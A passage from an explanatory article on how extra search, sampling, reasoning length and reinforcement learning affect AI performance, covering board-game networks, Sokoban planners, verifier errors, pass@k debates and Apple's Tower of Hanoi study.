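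Jones noticed that a Hex model with twice the compute of its opponent wins about two-thirds of the time, and compared this to a simpler game. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins 200/300 of the time. Perhaps each Hex model in effect has a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and the model with the better strategy wins. For now, Jones calls the similarity between the two games serendipity.

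Later results suggest that it is indeed a coincidence. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, write the expected score of a player with compute C₁ against one with C₂ as

C₁^α / (C₁^α + C₂^α)

The random-number game has α = 1. Jones's data give about 1.3, so the random-number game matches even Hex only approximately. When Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero on the board games Connect Four and Pentago, α was 0.55 in both, which means doubling the compute gives an expected score of only 59%. They don't know why Hex differs. The cause may be the game itself, or that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth fixed.

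Jones then varied the search during play, from 1 to 512 positions per move on the 9×9 board. Ten times more training compute could cut the search needed for the same rating by a factor of about 15. A model that needed to search 450 positions per move would need only 30 after ten times the training, and two after a hundred times. At one position per move, there is no search left to remove. Replacing a thousandfold increase in training would take about 3,400 times as much search, well beyond the range Jones tested. For a fixed network, the gains from search also levelled off.

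Jones was surprised that so little search compute could replace so much training compute, and suggests this is because search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. Whether extra training or extra search takes less compute overall therefore depends on how often people use the model. If training takes T compute and search takes s per move, ten times the training takes an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of s on every move, so the extra training is recovered after about 9.6 × T/s moves.

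### Grandmaster chess with almost no search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to move all the search into training. They took 10 million chess games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16 for a twentieth of a second on every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days to produce. They trained transformers to predict those estimates. During play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest estimate.

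The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a test set of other Lichess games, 14.7% of positions, mostly from early in the game, also appeared in the training data. But virtually every new game contains many positions that the network has never seen, so memorised answers can't explain its strength. Its rating against other programs on the site was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gap: humans resign lost positions that programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

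They also ran a tournament among programs:

| Program | Elo without tree search | Elo with tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2,299 | not tested |
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, the transformer's teacher | not tested | 2,711 |

AlphaZero gained 478 points and Leela 440 from a search of 400 visits per move. The transformer remained about 400 points below its teacher, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap. Adding layers helped only up to a certain depth. Smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters solved 80% of a set of puzzles with 8 layers, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32.

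The description "without search" needs two qualifications. First, scoring thirty moves and picking the best is already a minimal search under the definition used here, though more time can't improve the choice because there are no other moves to score. Second, the program had some help from Stockfish. The network gives a checkmate in three moves and one in five the same value, so it can switch between plans and never finish a won game. When the network gave each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, Stockfish chose among them. This probably helped the network win those positions, but it doesn't explain how the network reached them.

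### Looking ahead within one pass

A chess network might play well because it recognises patterns, or because its layers work through future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates this in the network that suggests moves for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained by AlphaZero's method. The network has 15 layers and processes the 64 squares of the board as a language model processes tokens. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves in a single pass but a weaker version does not.

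In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal numbers for h4 should affect its choice of first move, even though that move goes to g6. Researchers tested this by altering each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and running the network on both versions. They then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original one. When they did this in a late middle layer for the square of White's second move, the odds of the correct first move fell, on average, by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the other squares, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

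They also found an attention head that carries information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. Removing that connection, one of about 1.5 million, sharply reduced the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple program could predict White's second move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that the network considers alternative lines.

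These experiments are convincing evidence that the network looks ahead in sharp tactical positions. They don't show that it does so in every position, because Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely.

A network can find the right line and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the same network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, 46% of which led to checkmate. Most required a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour a quiet, safe move. Adjusting the network's internal numbers to counter this tendency made it play the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

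The network also estimates who is winning. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so a program that compared just those two positions would nearly always have picked the correct move. A small amount of ordinary search can therefore recover an ability that the network has but does not use when it chooses a move in a single pass.

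### Thinking time in Sokoban

Leela's network stops after one pass, but some networks can keep processing the same position. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network that applies three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move. It learned from rewards alone, without being given a planning procedure. After training, the researchers made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it kept processing the same picture. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network showed no such gain.

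Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, examined what the extra steps do. They trained a similar network, with 1.29 million parameters, and could read its planned box movements from its internal numbers, often up to 50 steps in advance. The plan became longer and more accurate during the waiting steps. Without these steps, the network sometimes pushed the first box too early and blocked the others. Six waiting steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, but the share dropped slightly with more than 16.

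The network also takes extra computing time on its own. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of these early circles. Replacing a circle with the same number of waiting steps usually did not change the route the network took afterwards. Training had evidently favoured using more inference compute on positions where it had not finished planning.

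Is this search? Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found an internal plan that affects the network's moves, and suggested that the network searches from both ends. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible paths, next to the boxes and next to the targets.
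2. Each repetition extends the paths by about a square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. A path that hits an obstacle gets negative values, which spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over.
4. Where paths conflict, the one with the stronger values suppresses the others.

This has much in common with search, including a form of backtracking. But the earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network scores several complete plans and picks the best, though they have low confidence in this conclusion. "Refining a plan" may describe the process better, although a refined plan can still solve a level that the first draft would have made unsolvable.

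The method has a limit that extra steps do not remove. With a modified output stage, the network could play on larger boards than the 10×10 ones it had trained on. It solved simple zigzag levels up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16, however many steps it had, probably because long paths fade before they are complete. In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the network solved a 40×40 level, so the limit was in the weights.

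Ordinary tree search remained stronger on the hardest levels but took much longer. One of Guez's networks solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of testing, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% in 10 hours.

### Running the same layers for longer

Some networks trained on small mazes can solve much larger ones by repeating the same few layers more times. In 2021 Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks of this kind on 9×9 mazes. With more repetitions than in training, the networks could solve somewhat larger mazes, but after many more their answers deteriorated. Arpit Bansal and colleagues corrected this in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022). They gave the network the original maze again at every repetition, and trained it to improve partly finished answers regardless of how many repetitions had come before. Networks trained on 9×9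 mazes then solved most 59×59 mazes and some 201×201 mazes.

A simple rule shows how this is possible. It repeatedly fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the exit. In a maze without loops, this removes every dead end and leaves only the route. Each step depends only on neighbouring squares, so the rule works on a maze of any size, but larger mazes have longer dead ends and need more repetitions.

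If a network has learned a rule like this, it has learned a procedure that finishes. Running it longer lets it complete a larger input, which the working definition does not count as qualitatively new behaviour. Training is then mostly responsible for the result, because it found a procedure that works beyond the training examples. Someone who knew only the network's results on 9×9 mazes would still be surprised, because they could not have predicted what more repetitions would do without knowing the rule.

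The learned rule may also work on fewer kinds of problem than it seems to. Taufeeque and colleagues cite an objection by Knutson and colleagues that such networks don't generalise well or implement correct algorithms. In 2024, Knutson and colleagues found that maze networks could handle larger mazes but often failed on other kinds of maze, such as those with loops. Filling in dead ends also fails on mazes with loops, because every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours.

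Looped language models apply the same idea to text, passing it through one block of layers several times before choosing the next token. This adds sequential steps without adding parameters or written text. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters, using a random number of repetitions that averaged 32. Its scores rose with more repetitions at the time of use and then levelled off, later on school mathematics than on easier tests. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues trained models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on four repetitions. These matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters, but tended to get worse when run for more than four repetitions. Neither paper reports anything like the jump from 9×9 to 59×59 mazes. There may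 be no single rule in language that a model can repeat indefinitely.

### Does training favour inner search?

The debate about whether training tends to produce networks that search predates most of these experiments. It goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training favours simple solutions, and that a search procedure with a simple goal is a very compact way to produce complicated behaviour.

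In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) objects that a short program can be extremely slow. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. Training selects for the best result from a fixed amount of compute, perhaps 50 sequential steps, rather than for the shortest program, and compute the network uses to compare candidates can't be used to judge the situation well. Vendrov therefore expects training to produce a loose bundle of heuristics more often than a search.

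johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replies that efficient search rarely tries out one complete plan after another. To plan a trip to the shops, a busy person first finds a free hour, ignoring everything else, and only then chooses a shop. Ignoring some of the constraints gives a rough guide to the full problem, and this trick works for many kinds of problem. Search can also reuse itself. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle contains a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so a compact network would do well to have one search procedure that accepts any goal.

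Vendrov and johnswentworth partly disagree about what "search" means. Vendrov uses it for a process that evaluates many candidates, while johnswentworth uses it for anything that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan. The Sokoban network fits neither definition well, since it evaluates few complete plans and handles only one kind of problem. Their premises can still be checked separately.

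**Training favours compact solutions.** The modular-addition networks described earlier support this up to a point, because weight decay favoured one general method over thousands of memorised answers. Vendrov answers that small weights are not the same as a short program, and that people could shrink models like GPT-3 only about twofold before the models got much worse. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, thought small weights and short programs might be mathematically related, but they did not settle the question.

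**Search uses more compute than it is worth in a fixed budget.** Leela's network is evidence against the strong form of this claim, since some look-ahead was evidently worth its compute within 15 layers. The forgotten puzzles support Vendrov's view, because learned preferences for safe moves often overruled the look-ahead. The network seems best described as a mixture of look-ahead and learned preferences, and Vendrov accepted in the comments that networks may already be learning such a mixture.

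**Varied problems require search.** The Sokoban networks trained on 900,000 different levels and learned something close to planning. But Vendrov had made an exception for settings with few shortcuts, such as random mazes, so both sides could have predicted this result. It doesn't show what happens where heuristics work well.

**Search reuses itself on smaller problems.** Vendrov conceded that general ways of producing heuristics are a strong argument for inner search, but thought the reuse argument applied only to recurrent networks, which the transformers of 2022 were not. Looped language models are recurrent, and a model that reads its own intermediate text can also return to a subproblem, so the reuse argument now applies to more systems than it did then.

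The least tested part of johnswentworth's case is the claim that networks acquire a procedure that accepts any goal. Leela's network was trained only to win at chess, and the Sokoban networks only to put boxes on targets. An experiment could give a trained Sokoban network a different goal, such as clearing a path to the door, and measure how much retraining it needs. johnswentworth expects that networks' abilities could rise rapidly if they acquire a general procedure after learning many heuristics.

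## Language models that reason before they answer

Unlike looped networks, most language models take extra steps by writing more text. They also pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce many different answers. A system therefore has to divide its inference compute between generating longer answers and generating more of them.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to use compute while answering. A model trying to prove a theorem can write one long line of thought, checking and revising as it goes. It can write many complete proofs, and a vote or a verifier then picks one. Or the system can score several unfinished proofs, continue the promising ones and drop the rest.

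Each use can fail. A model that starts a single line of thought from a misconception recovers only if it notices the error and goes back. When a model writes several complete proofs, one may be correct but not be selected. A search that drops the only opening leading to a proof cannot find that proof later, however long it runs. Many systems combine the three. In *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) used techniques of this kind to raise a model's accuracy from about 15% to about 52% without changing its weights.

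### Many attempts at one problem

If one attempt is right with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So

chance of at least one right answer in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
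| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts looks useless after ten attempts, but a thousand attempts will include at least one correct answer about 63% of the time. More attempts don't help if the chance of success on each one is zero. That chance is rarely exactly zero, because language models give almost any text some tiny probability, but a chance of 10⁻³⁰ is effectively zero in practice.

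If a test has equal numbers of problems in the first three rows, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve roughly one more row. The share of problems solved then rises in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, much as it did for chess positions with combinations at different depths. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found such lines over four orders of magnitude in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in open-source software, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive the same straight line from a theory that treats reasoning as a partly random walk through learned skills.

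By the working definition, a model combined with a reliable checker gains qualitatively new behaviour in this way, although the model itself hasn't changed. The gain on a problem is also fairly easy to forecast once someone has seen a few successes on it.

Voting needs no checker, because the system returns its most common answer. Suppose the right answer comes up in 40% of attempts, one particular wrong answer in 30%, and the rest are scattered. A vote among 100 attempts is then right about 88% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is nearly always right. If the two percentages are swapped, a single attempt is right 30% of the time, but a vote among 100 is right only about 12% of the time and a vote among 1,000 almost never. With unlimited attempts, voting solves exactly the problems where the model's most common answer is right. Accuracy therefore approaches a fixed limit as attempts increase,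 and it can fall along the way if a test has many hard problems.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Now suppose a verifier passes every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones, and the model is right once in a thousand attempts. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 are right and pass. The other 99,900 are wrong, and 999 of them pass too. Only 100 of the 1,099 accepted answers, about 9%, are right. In general,

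share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

where f is the share of wrong answers that pass. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make it more certain that some answer will pass, but no more likely that the answer is right.

For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier could pass only about one in every 9,000 wrong answers. Here compute may help more with checking answers than with generating them. A second verifier with independent errors would cut f, the share of wrong answers that pass, to 0.01% and raise the share of accepted answers that are right to 91%. But independence is hard to get, since two sets of tests for the same program tend to miss the same faults.

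Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem on short programming tasks. They accepted any program that passed a task's standard tests, then graded it with a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. For several of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy in one attempt, so no number of attempts could bring them up to GPT-4o's level.

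The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when compute was free. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 50% chance that each attempt is right, and half are hard, with a 0.1% chance. The verifier again passes 1% of wrong answers. Ten attempts find a right answer to nearly every easy task. Almost all answers accepted after that are for hard tasks, and 91% of those are wrong. If the harm from a faulty program equals the benefit from a working one, the system should stop after ten attempts.

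An Oxford thesis by Brown (2025) found that, with automatic checks, many attempts by the small model Llama-8b beat one attempt by GPT-4o on every task studied. This is compatible with the ceiling that imperfect checks impose, because such results depend heavily on the checks. A study that uses the same tests to select and grade answers counts every false positive as a success. Formal mathematics has no such ceiling because a proof checker passes no wrong proofs.

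### Checking unfinished work

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. On average, one complete attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so finding a correct solution takes about 10,000 steps. If a checker could judge each step as soon as the model wrote it, the model would need an average of two tries per step, or 20 steps in all.

The saving shrinks quickly if the checker makes mistakes. If it accepts one in ten wrong steps, each accepted step is right 91% of the time, but all ten steps are right only 39% of the time. Rejecting correct steps can be just as harmful if the system never returns to them. Hariri and colleagues point out that dropping an unfinished answer is safe only if the test proves that no continuation can succeed, which learned scores generally cannot do. KataGo's search had the same problem with rings of stones.

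### Training a model to think for longer

A model can only use a long line of thought if it has learned to write a useful one. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made teaching this skill the main approach. Two charts in the announcement showed accuracy on competition mathematics rising with the logarithm of compute, one for training compute and the other for the compute used on each answer. OpenAI did not publish the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and described its training.

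The training is reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the usual procedure:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, for example eight.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
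4. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in the others.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The training doesn't reward length or grade the reasoning, but if attempts in which the model checks its work are right more often, checking becomes more common. DeepSeek reported that the answers of R1-Zero, a version trained this way without worked examples, grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% with voting.

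Curves for individual models usually rise and then flatten, as the comparison of Qwen-3.6-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash showed at the start. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures this curve within single chains of thought. It interrupts six reasoning models at many points, asks for an answer at each, and plots accuracy against the amount of thinking so far. Further thinking at first corrects more answers than it spoils, but later it mostly leaves accuracy unchanged, and drops in accuracy become relatively more common. Between 41% and 74% of the thinking came after accuracy had peaked.

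### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, this happens to more than 99% of groups of eight. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve some of the time, which raises the question of whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

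Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which they compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models. The comparison used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts on mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

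Two hypothetical problems show how the curves can cross. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

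Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's right answers to the hardest school problems it solved, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems. They concluded that training had made good reasoning more frequent but had not added new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, did expand what a model could solve.

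Much of this evidence looks weaker after a statistical re-examination. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested nine publicly available trained models under their usual token limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one crossing was statistically significant, and only narrowly. It was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The token limit also distorts the comparison. At 8,000 tokens per answer, one base model reached the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained version. Raising the limit to 32,000 cut the trained model's lead at one attempt from 19.1 percentage points to 7.6 and revealed a crossing that the lower limit had hidden.

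Yang then ran four trained models on 1,060 fresh competition problems with the higher limit:

| Trained model | Lead over base at 1 attempt | Lead over base at 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points |

The crossings are significant for the two smaller models and absent in the larger ones, so crossing is not a general rule. Even where it happens, the loss comes from few problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. About 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model had solved were lost like the second one, with the trained model repeatedly giving the same wrong answer. Giving it up to 4,096 tokens of correct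 working to start from did not fix most of these failures. On average, the training improved results on hard problems.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) nevertheless calls a small experiment on Qwen3-14B decisive evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those two scores equal 20/30 and 19/30, so if the test had 30 problems, the decline was a single problem. Yang estimates that detecting small crossings takes thousands of problems.

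When a model fails every attempt at a problem, reinforcement learning has no success to reward, so the model needs another source of help. Cai and colleagues found such problems by having the model attempt each one 256 times. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on worked solutions to them, and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone. This shows that a few dozen examples can enable a model to earn reward on problems it previously failed on every attempt. The solutions came from a teacher, so the result doesn't show that a model can extend its own limits.

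Reinforcement learning alone has more room to produce new behaviour when a task has many steps. If a model gets each of 30 steps right half the time, it completes the task about once in a billion attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it completes the task 21% of the time. The model could already do each step, but without training it would not have completed the task in any practical number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this view with theory and experiments, arguing that training on solvable parts builds reasoning paths that were absent from the base model. The example also suggests that a behaviour can be both new and the result of sharpening existing skills.

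Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report results that support this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They trained models over many turns to act, observe the result and act again. The trained models outperformed their base models no matter how many attempts both were given, yet their individual actions were no better. In a programming task and a navigation game, the trained model chose the better next action in fewer than half of the situations tested. It did better after mistakes. When the researchers planted a wrong move, the trained model chose the better action about two-thirds of the time and went on to finish 51.3% of the navigation games, compared with 38.6% for the base model. Recovering takes extra turns, so the lead shrank or vanished when the turn limit was tight.

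*KARL* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that searches documents. Training let it solve questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Sixteen failures are weak evidence of inability, since a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) makes a stronger claim about puzzles involving space and images. It reports that the base model found practically no valid solutions however many attempts it made, while the trained model succeeded. The skill carried over to real maps.

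Whether the behaviour is qualitatively new therefore depends on the inference budget. With one attempt, reinforcement learning clearly lets models solve problems that their base models cannot solve reliably. With hundreds of attempts and a reliable checker, the base models could already solve many of the same mathematics problems. On long tasks, a base model's chance of success can be so small that the comparison at hundreds of attempts no longer matters. Most of the experiments used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about how far much larger training runs can go.

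### Where more thinking lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which reasoning models get worse as they think longer. One task is to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, when the prompt also contains irrelevant statements about probability. With little or no thinking, all the models got nearly every question right. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. It often reached the simple answer in its written reasoning, then went back to the distracting numbers. When the irrelevant material was program code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more thinking.

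The experiments varied the length of reasoning in two ways. One set-up requested a certain amount of thinking, and the other sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but only in the second set-up. That drop doesn't show that the extra thinking caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is already confused. Opus 4's accuracy fell in both set-ups, which is much better evidence that extra thinking does harm.

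Results were similar on logic puzzles, where longer answers to the same puzzle tended to be less accurate, yet Opus 4 did better when asked to think more. Thinking longer did not hurt performance on standard arithmetic tests. When the task was to predict students' grades, it led some models to rely on plausible but irrelevant facts. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this.

Longer thinking can also lower accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. In the October 2026 measurements of six models, accuracy at the end of thinking was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak during thinking. That gap overstates what a user could gain by stopping early, because the best stopping point is known only afterwards and varies between attempts at the same question. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts the point where accuracy starts to fall at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for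 hard ones, so a fixed budget will be too long for some questions and too short for others.

Extra thinking may also make little difference. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), turning it on or off changed the errors of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 by less than 5% on one set of difficult long-range forecasts, though it helped GPT-5.1 on shorter-range ones.

These declines seem to depend more on how a model is trained than on longer reasoning itself. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that initially answered questions about sound worse, or no better, when they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of about 77%.

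### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the best-known argument against reasoning models. They tested models on puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

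According to ACS's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds*, ordinary language models did best on easy puzzles, while reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on medium ones. Both kinds failed completely on hard ones. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles got hard enough, although they had tokens left. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* highlights that the models failed at about the same puzzle size even when they were given the solution method.

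By the same arithmetic as in the 50-step task earlier, a complete failure of this kind needs no sudden loss of reasoning. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of moves right and never corrects a mistake:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically none |

At ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 15 disks also takes about 330,000 tokens, more than many models of the time could handle. The software developer Simon Willison raised this objection, which could explain failures on the largest puzzles but not on those with solutions well within the models' limits. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and suggests that the model wrote less because it judged the full list impractical.

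The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sided with Apple in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, noting that a computer program had solved the puzzle in 1957. He conceded that many people make mistakes with eight disks. The engineer Sean Goedecke objected to the choice of puzzle, because carrying out a known procedure thousands of times is different from the reasoning that mathematics requires. That seems right, and it explains why the hint didn't help, since the models' difficulty was in executing the method.

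Later experiments confirm that written reasoning is weak at executing many steps. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked twelve models for a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of items into another. Accuracy fell below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. GPT-4o solved 78% of the ten-step puzzles and 34% of the 30-step ones. A constant error rate per step would have given about 47% at 30 steps, so errors seem to become more frequent as the working gets longer. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a limit in the transformer's attention, because further training on good solutions raised accuracy by less than three percentage points. But longer puzzles also require a harder search for the right moves, which could produce the same decline. The theorems on chain of thought don't rule out either explanation.

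Voting on each step separately removes much of the problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) assigns each move of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi to a separate model call, and repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. If single calls are right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that the wrong answer wins a vote is about (1/99)ᵏ. The system would then complete all 1,048,575 moves without an error 34% of the time with k = 3, and 99% of the time with k = 4, using about four calls per move. The real system completed the puzzle without an error. Repeating whole solutions would have failed, since none of them would have been right. The method works only if someone knows how to split the task into steps that a model can do separately.

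Models can also write a program instead of listing the moves. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, models that could run code solved 76% to 94% of the puzzles, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning. A few lines of code solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, and today's models routinely write and run far longer programs. Newer models have improved at keeping track of things without tools. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on a puzzle that tests working memory, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.48 and 0.73. Apple's experiment measured how long a procedure the models of early 2025 could carry out in writing, so it is an outdated measure of the problems that a current model with a computer can solve.

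## AI agents given very large budgets

A model that can use a computer can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again until its token budget runs out. Evaluators have recently let models work like this for tens of millions of tokens, and occasionally for billions. On some kinds of task the models keep solving more problems as the budget grows, while on others they stop improving early.

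### How an agent uses ten million tokens

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software. Someone gives it a goal, such as repairing a fault in a program, and it repeats a short cycle:

1. The model reads the task and a record of everything done so far.
2. It writes some reasoning and a command, for example to open a file or run a test.
3. An ordinary program executes the command and adds the result to the record.
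4. The model reads the result and decides whether to continue, correct a mistake or try another approach.

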